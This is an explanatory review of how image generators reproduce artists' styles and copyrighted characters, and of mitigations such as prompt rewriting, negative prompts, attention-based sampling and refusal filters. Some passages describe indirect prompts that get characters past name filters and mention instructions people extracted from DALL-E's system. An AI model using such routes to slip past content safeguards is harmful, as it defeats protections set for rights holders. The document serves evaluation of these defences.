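A similarity score doesn't show which features a picture shares with an artist's work. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) presents ArtSavant, a tool designed to identify those features. It treats style as a property of a body of work, not of a single image, and compares a set of pictures with about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists.

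The tool has two parts, DeepMatch and TagMatch. DeepMatch is a classifier that predicts the artist of each picture in a set and accepts an answer only if it matches at least half of them to the same artist. It was right for 73% of individual real paintings, and it identified 89% of the artists when it combined its predictions across a set. TagMatch describes each picture with tags from a list of 260, covering things like colour, brushwork, medium and subject, and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work and are rare elsewhere. It identified only 62% of the artists, but a user can inspect and dispute the tag combinations behind its answer.

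Those reasons are sometimes weak. For Loiseau, TagMatch reported that none of the other 371 artists had the combination "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic". That is hard to believe, because the description seems to fit many Monet paintings. It also includes a subject, landscape, so TagMatch doesn't fully separate style from content. The researchers had three people check each of 1,000 tags. A majority rejected 17% of the tags, and all three people agreed on only 51%.

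### Results from prompts that name an artist

Nearly all the measurements of artists' styles in generated pictures come from named prompts. They show what a model can imitate on request.

Moayeri and colleagues prompted three older models for particular works, with prompts such as "the starry night by Vincent Van Gogh". On average, DeepMatch recognized the intended artist for 20% of the 372 artists. The models may also be able to imitate some of the other 80%, because the vote hides weaker imitation and another prompt might work better. But every prompt included the title of a real painting, so some matches may come from the painting's subject rather than the artist's style.

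Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with several kinds of prompt and checked whether the most similar real image was tagged with the artist named in the prompt. The tag matched for 24.5% of pictures generated from "A painting in the style of" an artist. When the prompt also asked for a woman, a house or a dog, the figure fell to 11%, 6% and 5%. The model may imitate artists less well on subjects they rarely painted, or the measure may still depend partly on subject matter. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Naming an artist can also bring in the artist's usual subjects. When the researchers named two artists and no subject, most of the pictures showed women, whom those artists often painted.

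The same study found that version 2.1 barely imitated the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, though version 1.4 had imitated him. The researchers later learned of a press report that the developer had removed his work from the training data. That would explain the low score, but version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so using his name in a prompt may have lost its effect.

The largest study of named prompts is *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 1.95 million pictures made with the names of 110 artists and tested whether software could identify the name in the prompt from the picture alone. Simple prompts had the form "A picture of [content] in the style of [artist]". Complex prompts came from real Midjourney users, with the artist's name swapped for another. The table shows how often a classifier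 trained on such pictures identified the right name out of 100, where guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Image generator | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 76% | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65% | 40% |
| PixArt-Σ | 42% | 13% |

Long prompts lower accuracy because the rest of the prompt weakens the effect of the artist's name. Su and colleagues confirmed this by generating the same pictures with and without the name. The best method could tell whether a prompt had named any artist 92.5% of the time for simple prompts but only 71% for complex ones, when guessing would give 50%. This evidence is much stronger than that of Somepalli and colleagues, who conclude that complex prompts increase style copying, even though their own examples showed visible copying mostly with short prompts.

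Naming more artists also made identification harder. Methods trained on one generator's pictures didn't work well on another's, so a classifier that works on SDXL may fail on a newer model.

A test can identify which artist a prompt named without detecting that artist's actual style. Su and colleagues also applied the style measure of Somepalli and colleagues to simple SDXL prompts. The measure found the right name 66% of the time when it compared the pictures with other generated ones, but only 32% of the time when it compared them with the artists' real works. The generated reference set was far larger, which probably accounts for some of the gap. But a model may also give a name a consistent look that isn't very close to the artist's work. For example, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion often relied on a few famous works, especially the swirls of *Starry Night*,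 when asked for a painting in Van Gogh's style.

Artists' names may have little effect on the output of newer models. Su and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 and got much the same photorealistic pictures with an artist's name in the prompt as without it. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, but think the models might still produce a style if the prompt described it. Testing only with names could therefore miss a model's ability to imitate an artist.

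### Studio Ghibli

In March 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generation to ChatGPT, and users shared many photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. These users had asked for the style, so their images show what the model could do on request. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) also tested requests for the style and found that the results closely matched Ghibli's vivid colours and soft contours.

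A studio's style is the work of many people over many films, which makes it even harder to define than one painter's. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compared the attributes of Ghibli-style pictures with those catalogued from the films. The matches were spread fairly evenly over the films, which the paper presents as a sign of broad stylistic understanding rather than copying from a few examples. But comparing attributes can't establish which films a model learned from.

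Ghibli's style can also be described without naming the studio. The prompt in *FilmWorld* (2026), a system that turns novels into films, contains the phrase "Studio Ghibli animation style" and then lists soft watercolour textures, warm pastel colours, gentle natural lighting and painterly backgrounds. Running this prompt without the studio's name would show how much of the look comes from the description, but it would still be an indirect prompt rather than a generic one. None of these studies tested whether a request for just a cartoon of a girl in a meadow produces an image in Ghibli's style.

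### What models draw when nobody asks for a style

Su and colleagues found no artist's name in 74.5% of a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts. When a prompt doesn't name an artist or describe a style, models use their default styles, which are quite distinctive.

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four leading open models the same prompts, which specified no style. A classifier could tell which model had made a picture essentially every time. People choosing between two models were right only 63% of the time, so much of the difference is too subtle for most viewers. Some of it can still be put into words. When other models wrote captions about each picture's style, the generator could be identified from the captions alone 66–69% of the time, against 25% by chance. Captions about backgrounds associated FLUX.2 with warmth and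 Qwen-Image with dark, green scenes. These are the models' own default styles, and the study didn't compare them with any artist's work.

Mentioning a past century in a prompt can be enough to change the medium of the image. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". An automatic classifier labelled 93% of SDXL's 17th-century pictures as engravings, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 mostly produced paintings. Asking SDXL for photorealism reduced the share of engravings only to 83%. A default medium can therefore persist even when the prompt asks for something else, but thousands of artists have made engravings, so this result doesn't show that SDXL reproduces a particular artist's style.

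The study of Midjourney's default images by Simonen and colleagues comes closest to providing evidence about particular artists. One default image reminded the researchers of the Romantic painter Caspar David Friedrich, and others reminded them of Hieronymus Bosch and Pieter Bruegel the Elder. These are impressions, and the researchers didn't measure the resemblance.

One possible cause of default looks is the extra training that many models receive to make pictures people rate highly. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues that such training favours whichever kind of picture scores best until the others disappear. If that kind happened to resemble a popular illustrator's work, the model might produce pictures in her style for users who had never heard of her. This is speculation, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often ordinary prompts without a style word return a particular artist's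 or studio's style.

### A test for unprompted style

Existing tools can measure whether an image generator reproduces an artist's style. The main test is whether its pictures resemble that artist's work more than the work of other artists with a similar style.

1. Write prompts that specify only content, such as "a bakery on a street corner", and use the same ones for every artist. Leave out media, movements and periods, and avoid any artist's signature subjects. Many models will return photographs, so run a second set that adds a broad medium, such as "children's book illustration", and report it separately.
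2. Collect a reference set of perhaps 100 works for each artist, covering different subjects and periods. A set made up of Van Gogh's night skies would test for night skies.
3. Choose a comparison group of ten or more similar artists before generating anything. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, compiled works by 2,785 artists, including film and game illustrators and picture-book artists, which would be a better source for this than a collection of old paintings. For Ghibli, the group should include other hand-drawn animation, especially by Studio Ponoc, which former Ghibli staff founded.
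4. Check the style measure on real works that aren't in the reference sets. If it can't tell the artist from the comparison group, it can't detect imitation of her either. *DiffSim* (2025) offers a newer measure to try in that case.
5. Calculate the excess similarity of each picture $x$ to artist $a$ over the comparison group $G$:

$$E(x) = s(x, a) - \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{b \in G} s(x, b)$$

Here $s(x, a)$ is the picture's similarity to the artist's prototype, and $|G|$ is the number of artists in the group.

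The following numbers are invented. A tester checks a model for the style of illustrator A, with 200 pictures in each row:

| Pictures | Similarity to A | Average similarity to group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no style word | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Drawn by other human illustrators | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Generated, same prompts "in the style of A" | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The pictures are nearly as similar to the comparison group's work as to A's, so the 0.62 alone doesn't show partial imitation. The human drawings, by people outside the group, are also slightly more similar to A's work than to the group's, perhaps because her work is fairly typical of illustration. Subtracting this excess from the pictures' excess leaves a difference of 0.03. If the excess has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both sets, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.01 to 0.05. The model therefore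 leans slightly towards A's style by default. When the prompt names her, the difference is 0.17, so the model can imitate her far more strongly than it does unasked.

An average can hide a few close imitations among many unrelated pictures. The tester should also find the excess that only 1% of the human drawings reach, and count the generated pictures that reach it. If 10 of the 200 do, that is 5%, compared with 1% of the human drawings, and someone who knows A's work should look at those ten.

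Testing many artists creates false alarms. Among 100 artists whom the model doesn't imitate, two or three would have an interval entirely above zero by chance. A model's house style can also mislead, because a model that makes everything warm and soft will show an excess for any illustrator whose work is warmer and softer than her group's. Running the same prompts on several models helps reveal this.

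Even a clear excess doesn't prove that the model learned the style from A's work, since the source may have been her imitators or artists who influenced her. A developer could test this by retraining the model without her work, but outsiders rarely have the training data or the money to do so.

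## Changing the prompt or the sampling

Retraining a model without particular images is expensive. A service can instead keep the same model and change how it makes each picture, either by replacing the prompt before generation starts or by altering the guidance and attention during generation.

### Prompt rewriting

In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used this for DALL-E 3. To test it on open models, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions adapted from ones that people had extracted from the DALL-E system. The extracted instructions may not match the originals exactly. Under the adapted version, GPT-4 must not describe copyrighted characters, even indirectly, and should instead write about 60 words on a different character with, for example, another colour or hair style.

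When the user types "Mario", GPT-4 writes a prompt for a fictional character inspired by classic video games, a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The rewritten prompt omits the name but keeps nearly everything that makes Mario recognizable, so it is an indirect prompt for Mario.

Rewrites that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the five words that occur most often with its name in captions, compared with 0.39 for rewrites that didn't produce it. He and colleagues also made 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by their similarity to the name, measured with the text encoder. The most similar rewrites produced 20 of the 50 characters, and the least similar produced 12.

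### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = g\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c_+) + (1-g)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c_-)$$

Here $c_+$ is the prompt, $c_-$ is the negative prompt and $g$ is the guidance scale, 3 in these tests. Suppose the service uses the rewritten prompt above as $c_+$ and "Mario" as $c_-$. If the network predicts 0.5 at some point in the image for the rewritten prompt and 0.6 for "Mario", the result is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, which moves the image away from what the sampler would have drawn for "Mario".

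Using "Mario" as the negative prompt works badly if the user's prompt is also just "Mario". The two predictions are the same, so $3\epsilon - 2\epsilon = \epsilon$. The negative prompt cancels the guidance, but the remaining prediction is still conditioned on "Mario".

### The CopyCat mitigation experiment

He et al. tested both measures on their CopyCat benchmark of the 50 characters from the trigger experiment. The table shows how many of the 50 the detector recognized in pictures from Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs. The ten keywords are the five closest to the character's name in the text encoder's embedding space and the five that appear with the name most often in captions.

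| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone roughly halved the number of characters generated. The fullest negative prompt alone left 21, probably in part because of the cancellation described above. The two together left about four. The combination also reduced the count from 33 to 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28 to 11 on a video model.

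The pictures stayed consistent with the request, with a CONS score of 0.75 without the measures and 0.81 with both. But CONS measures only whether a picture matches a general description like "cartoon mouse", so a picture can score well even if it loses most of the details in the prompt.

The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect by itself. A negative prompt has to describe what to avoid as something the model can draw.

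### Knowing which character to avoid

He and colleagues took the names and keywords for their negative prompts from their own list of characters, but a service has only the user's prompt. It can easily find the name in a prompt that says "Mario", but if the prompt is a description, it has to work out which character the description fits. When the researchers supplied the name for the negative prompt, descriptions produced 10 characters instead of 21, and five keywords produced 12 instead of 20.

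They also tested whether software could detect such prompts, using 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. When asked whether the text resembled any copyrighted character, a language model flagged 94% of the descriptions and 3% of the ordinary prompts. Searching a database of character descriptions for similar text did slightly worse, at 91% and 4%.

These results probably overstate how well detection would work on generic prompts. The researchers chose ordinary prompts that were unlikely to cause copyright problems, so the test left out innocent-looking prompts that do produce characters. The scores also measure only whether the software detected a character, not whether it could identify the right one. A language model might identify Mario from "videogame, plumber", but "animated toys" doesn't describe a specific character. A negative prompt listing every possible character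 wouldn't fit into the 77 tokens that Stable Diffusion's text encoder takes.

### PREGen: returning the most generic picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, propose making many pictures and returning the most typical one. Their reasoning is that a character's distinctive features should be rare among pictures made from a generic prompt. The method, PREGen, works as follows:

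1. GPT-4 rewrites the user's prompt, then writes 20 different versions of the rewritten prompt.
2. The image generator makes one picture from each version, using a negative prompt.
3. The software calculates how far each picture is from the other 19 and returns the one with the smallest average distance:

$$y_{\text{generic}} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $n$ is 20, and $d$ is the distance between two pictures after CLIP has converted them into lists of numbers.

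Chiba-Okabe and Su tested PREGen on the CopyCat characters, with three runs per model. "Standard" means rewriting the prompt and adding a negative prompt with the character's name and five keywords. PREGen uses the same kind of negative prompt.

| Model and prompt | No measures | Standard | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
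| Stable Diffusion XL, name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α, description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

PREGen did better than the standard method with names, but with descriptions the standard method left little to improve. Finding no characters in 150 pictures is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%. PREGen generates 20 pictures for every one the user sees, and its pictures follow the prompt less closely. On a 0-to-1 score for how well the picture matches the full description, Playground's score fell from 0.82 with no measures to 0.73 with the standard method and 0.69 with PREGen.

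PREGen doesn't identify which character to avoid, because Chiba-Okabe and Su also assume that something supplies the name for the negative prompt. Picking the most typical picture needs no name, but it can select the character if the character is the typical picture. For example, if we invent distances of 0.1 between two pictures of Mario, 0.3 between two other plumbers, and 0.4 between Mario and any other plumber, six Marios among 20 pictures are enough for the method to choose Mario. His average distance from the other pictures is then 0.321, compared with 0.332 for the other plumbers. The method chooses him even though he appears in only 30% of the pictures, because those pictures are more alike than the pictures of other plumbers.

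The researchers found a case of this with Stable Diffusion XL, whose pictures for "an Italian plumber" looked so much like Mario that the measure rated an image of him as less original than typical pictures from that prompt. They added prompt rewriting partly for this reason, so the results depend on how well GPT-4 removes Mario from the prompt.

### Asking the generator to be original

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025) adds instructions to the prompt. The "chain-of-thought" version tells the generator to imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist, and check that the image is legally distinct from the copyrighted one. The "task instruction" version asks for an original creation with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. Both borrow from techniques for language models,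 but these image generators don't carry out steps of reasoning and process the instructions only as more description of what to draw.

The researchers had people judge pictures generated for the 50 CopyCat characters. The table shows the share judged to infringe copyright. Rewriting the prompt here means replacing the character's name with ten keywords.

| Measures | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
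|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Chain-of-thought only | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| Task instruction only | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Negative prompt only | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, plus chain-of-thought | 0% | 2% | 6% |

Task instructions did little by themselves on Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt. They worked much better on Stable Diffusion 2, but the researchers had selected the wording by trying variants on that model. The gains in the last row are small. On Stable Diffusion 3, the drop from 10% to 2% means a change from five characters to one, out of 50.

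Negative prompts alone did better than in the CopyCat experiment. Sarna and colleagues used stronger guidance. They also put the character's name inside a sentence, so the two predictions didn't cancel exactly. But for some characters, Stable Diffusion 3 returned only an empty background. All these negative prompts contained the character's name, so this study doesn't help with generic prompts either.

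### Swapping the character for a learned substitute

Replacing "Mario" with "a plumber" can change the whole picture, including the background. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, instead train a substitute for each character, which they call an anchor. It is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word, and training adjusts it to minimize

$$\alpha\,\|f_L(\hat{x}_{\text{name}}) - f_L(\hat{x}_{\text{anchor}})\|^2 - \beta\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{anchor})\|^2$$

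averaged over many noisy images. In the first term, $\hat{x}_{\text{name}}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{anchor}}$ are the pictures the network predicts from the name and from the anchor, and $f_L$ blurs them. This term rewards an anchor that gives the character's rough outline. The second term uses $x_t$, a noisy version of a real picture of the character. The minus sign rewards an anchor that makes the network bad at recovering that picture, so the substitute's details differ from the character's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two aims.

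During generation, the software waits until the layout has settled, then swaps the name for the anchor. It also blends the anchor into the padding at the end of the prompt. Without this blending, an automatic detector recognized the character about twice as often, which fits Kim and No's finding that the padding strongly influences the picture.

The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 80 animated characters with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector recognized the character in 66.9% of pictures made without negative prompts or the anchors, 11.1% with negative prompts and 6.0% with the anchors. The anchors also changed the rest of the picture less than negative prompts did. On Z-Image, a newer model with a different architecture, 7.9% of pictures still showed the character.

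The swap happens only if the prompt contains a term on a list the researchers prepared for that character. "Videogame, plumber" would pass through unchanged unless somebody had listed "plumber", and then the software would alter every request for a plumber.

*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) tests character removal with some prompts that don't name the character. But its example, "A famous mouse character from an old American animation", still clearly describes Mickey Mouse, so it is an indirect prompt.

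### Sampling methods against near-exact copies

Other methods operate on the attention between each part of the image and the words of the prompt. They don't need a character's name because they check for signs of memorization during generation.

Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, look for tokens that receive far more attention than the rest of the prompt, by default more than three standard deviations above the average. Their method, GUARD, weakens attention to these trigger tokens and adds a third prediction to guidance:

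$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon^+ - \epsilon_\varnothing) - r\,(\epsilon^- - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon^-$ is the usual prediction with the prompt, and $\epsilon^+$ is the prediction with the trigger tokens weakened. The strengths $s$ and $r$ control how strongly the sampler moves towards $\epsilon^+$ and away from $\epsilon^-$, which would lead to the memorized image.

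*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* makes a narrower change by suppressing a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. For memorized prompts, a few heads in the early layers react unusually strongly to the text. Suppressing the three that reacted most strongly in each of the first four layers greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three that reacted least had almost no effect.

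*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead increases the prompt's influence on the image. Early in sampling, its method spreads each token's attention over neighbouring tokens, doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the padding's weight to a tenth. With the narrowest spread in the paper's worked example, a token keeps about 40% of its attention, or 80% after doubling, so a single trigger token loses some influence even though the words as a whole gain it. Doubling the weight made pictures fit the prompt better without making them more similar to the training image.

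The table shows the average SSCD similarity to the memorized training image, where many studies count anything above 0.5 as a copy.

| Method and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, near-exact copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.079 |
| Same method, template copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.776 | 0.517 |
| Same method, template copies, Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.735 | 0.193 |
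| *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.512 | 0.158 |
| Joo and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.547 | 0.209 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because Zhao and colleagues kept only prompts that scored above 0.7 to begin with. All three methods work well on near-exact copies, though the pictures fit the prompt somewhat less well. Template copies are harder to prevent. With GUARD, those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 still scored above 0.5 on average, and when Joo and colleagues tried their method on DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder, template matches fell only from 39% to 20%.

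A service could limit the damage to ordinary pictures by applying a mitigation only to prompts that look memorized. Joo and colleagues tried this with a detector set to mistakenly flag 5% of normal prompts. Average similarity on memorized prompts fell from 0.549 to 0.348. It fell to 0.208 when they applied the mitigation to every prompt.

### Why a character can survive

In these tests, a new picture of the same subject counts as a success. For a memorized prompt about Emma Watson as Belle, the method of Joo and colleagues returns a different picture of that subject. This is the right result for someone who wants to avoid copying a photograph. By the same standard, replacing a memorized picture of Mario with one of Mario in a new pose would be a success.

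The methods are also designed to keep the prompt's meaning. If a model has learned from thousands of pictures that a video-game plumber looks like Mario, then its meaning for "videogame, plumber" includes Mario. Steering away from one of those pictures doesn't remove the influence of the others. Giving the prompt's words more weight could even make Mario more likely, as stronger guidance can.

There is also little reason to expect character prompts to produce the warning signs that these methods look for. A memorized photograph often depends on a few trigger tokens, whereas many different combinations of words can produce a famous character. Some character prompts may still cause unusual attention, and weakening it might help in those cases. The three studies' results don't show whether it does, because they measured similarity to training images and didn't count generated characters. Running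 the CopyCat descriptions with and without each method would be an easy way to find out.

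## Blocking outputs while the capability remains

A service that can't stop its model from drawing Mario can still refuse the request or withhold the picture. This leaves the model unchanged, so the protection depends on how well the service can tell which requests or pictures to block.

### Where a service can block

Services can check a request at three points:

- A name list holds the names and known aliases of characters, and the service refuses any prompt that contains one. This is cheap and fast, but it misses indirect and generic prompts.
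- A prompt classifier is a model that reads the whole prompt and judges whether it asks for something against the rules. It can recognize a description of Mario, but it has little to go on with a prompt like "animated toys".
- An output filter examines the finished picture. It is the only one of the three that can catch a character when nothing in the prompt suggests one. By then the service has already spent the computing needed to make the picture.

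*InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, moves these checks inside the generation process. A small classifier reads the prompt in the encoded form that the image model already uses and labels it benign, risky or unsafe. The system leaves benign prompts alone and refuses unsafe ones. If a prompt is risky, the system shifts the encoding of the risky words towards safer content, to try to return an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. Partway through denoising, another check examines the current estimate of the finished picture and stops generation if it finds a problem. Stopping early skipped at least half of the denoising steps on those requests.

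On five open models, 97.9–98.8% of results were safe, and the system disturbed harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less than conventional checks did. These safety rates combine pornography, gore and characters, so they don't show how well the system blocks characters. The benchmark also has only five characters to block (Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob), and its prompts name them, so even a separate score for characters would provide little evidence about generic prompts.

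The benchmark includes prompts for lookalikes, which the system is supposed to let through. One is "a round blue robot animal without ears", which nearly describes Doraemon, a blue robot cat with no ears. When the models ran without protection, an automatic checker flagged at most 3.2% of pictures from any group of benign prompts, so by this measure the lookalike prompts rarely produced a character on the list.

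### What companies disclose

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed recent figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers a test with prompts written to break the service's rules on things like violence and sexual content. The company generated the pictures, had a grader pick out those that broke the rules, and worked out which of them each check would have caught:

| Share of rule-breaking pictures caught | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
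|---|---|---|
| Prompt check alone | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check alone | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The two checks complement each other well because they mostly miss different pictures. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 of 685 pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those 87 (69%), not far below its overall rate of 77%.

This combination would probably help less when a generic prompt happens to produce a character, because the prompt check has little to detect. The service would then depend mostly on the image check, which would miss about one in eight characters if it detected them as well as it detected violence and sexual content in standard mode.

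OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes similar checks for a later release. A language model first decides whether to refuse the request. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished picture. On another set of adversarial prompts, the two versions of the new model showed the user an unsafe picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences could be due to chance.

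The results for Images 2.5 cover nine policy areas, including hate, self-harm and political content, but not copyrighted characters. It is therefore unclear whether these checks screen for such characters and, if so, how well they detect them. Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the checks block.

Other companies' documents have similar gaps. Hoag and colleagues found that developers disclose less about protecting intellectual property than about filtering nudity or toxic content. According to their paper, Google's guidelines for its Imagen models describe safeguards for celebrities at both the prompt and image levels. OpenAI's older documentation for DALL-E 3 lists five safety measures but mentions intellectual property only when describing prompt rewriting.

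### What 14 generators refused

With so little disclosure, the best evidence comes from outside testing. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues tested 14 generators on 201 characters, celebrities and logos. For each target, they wrote three prompts that named it and six that described it without the name, for a total of 1,809 prompts. They generated two pictures per prompt unless the service refused the first, and used their detector to check each picture for recognizable material.

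The last column of this table divides the occurrence rate by the share of prompts that the generator didn't refuse.

| Generator | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Occurrence among prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| OpenAI DALL-E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
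| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open weights) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| PixArt-Σ (open weights) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 34% |

The detector's errors make the exact occurrence rates uncertain, but the refusal rates don't depend on the detector. All eleven commercial services refused at least one prompt, but only three refused more than a fifth of them. Services from the same company had similar refusal rates, which suggests that they share filters or policies.

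Titan refused half of the prompts, but recognizable material still appeared for 34% of the others, the same share as for FLUX.1-dev with no filter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a large share of the prompts Titan accepted involved logos. Even so, a model can refuse many prompts and still reproduce recognizable material in the pictures it does generate.

DALL-E 3 had the lowest reproduction rate among prompts it didn't refuse, at 20%, although it refused only 11% of prompts. Prompt rewriting may explain this, since a rewritten prompt can avoid a character without causing a refusal. The model may also be worse at drawing some of the targets. Either way, the refusal rate alone doesn't measure how well a service prevents reproduction.

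### Named prompts, indirect prompts and logos

Across the 14 generators, named prompts produced recognizable material about 50% of the time, compared with 27–28% for indirect prompts. The generators refused 7–8% of indirect prompts on average, but that average includes the three open models, so the commercial services alone refused roughly 9–10%.

Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of named prompts. Most of the named prompts they didn't refuse were for logos, which made up about a fifth of the benchmark. These services refused nearly every named prompt for a character or celebrity, but only 1–2% of all logo prompts. DALL-E 3, by contrast, refused logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts in only one category, superheroes and villains. Each company evidently decides for itself what to protect, so a service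 that reliably blocks Batman may still put a real company's logo on an invented product.

Hoag and colleagues also show sample results for Wonder Woman from four prompts on each of the 14 generators. The generators refused 15 of the 56 requests, and the detector found recognizable material in 40 of the 41 pictures they returned. In this small sample, refusal was almost the only thing that kept her from appearing. For the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused only 7 requests, but the detector found nothing recognizable in 30 pictures. The descriptions of him were vague, and some developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output.

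The refusal figures are somewhat uncertain. The services' error codes showed only that content moderation had stopped a request, not which check stopped it or why. Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead. They also warn that their prompts may have caused extra refusals, because most were written by a language model and many included details such as the target's profession or franchise.

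None of these results show how much the filters achieved, because nobody outside the companies could turn them off. There seems to be no published test comparing how often a commercial service produces characters with its filters on and off. A company could easily run one by adapting OpenAI's procedure for violence and sexual content. It would generate pictures with blocking disabled, record what each check would have done, and report how many pictures of characters the checks would have missed and how many harmless pictures they would have blocked. The count of harmless pictures would be meaningful only if the test included ordinary users' prompts as well as adversarial ones.

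### When the wording or the character is new

A stable safeguard against reproducing characters has to keep working for newly worded prompts, unlisted characters, and new releases of the model. It also has to work at large volume and after the weights become public.

Name lists fail when the wording changes. Prompt classifiers do better but can also be sensitive to wording. Nano Banana refused 39% of short descriptions of celebrities and 34% of long ones, but only 4% of keyword lists for the same people. Titan refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. An output filter depends much less on wording because it can recognize Mario in a picture whatever the user typed. People who try to evade any of these checks will sometimes succeed.

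Output filters can still miss characters they can't recognize or that the company hasn't chosen to block. *InGuard*'s benchmark, for example, counts Luffy, the hero of the manga *One Piece*, and SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star as harmless because they aren't among its five listed characters. A system could therefore get a perfect score while freely producing both.

Hoag and colleagues expected services to refuse famous targets much more often than less famous ones, but the refusal rates differed only by a factor of 1.2. This is mildly encouraging, but even the less famous targets weren't especially obscure, so the result may not extend to minor characters.

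When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it initially expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. According to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), owners couldn't request protection for all their work at once and had to submit individual requests for specific characters or videos. This makes owners responsible for building the list of protected material, and an illustrator with one little-known character is less likely to file a request than a large studio.

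Gamereactor reports that at launch Sora 2 blocked Western characters but allowed Japanese ones, including those from Pokémon and Dragon Ball. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not rights holders'. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a switch to an opt-in system three days after the launch. According to Cartoon Brew, he also promised rights holders "more granular control", including tools to decide how their characters could appear.

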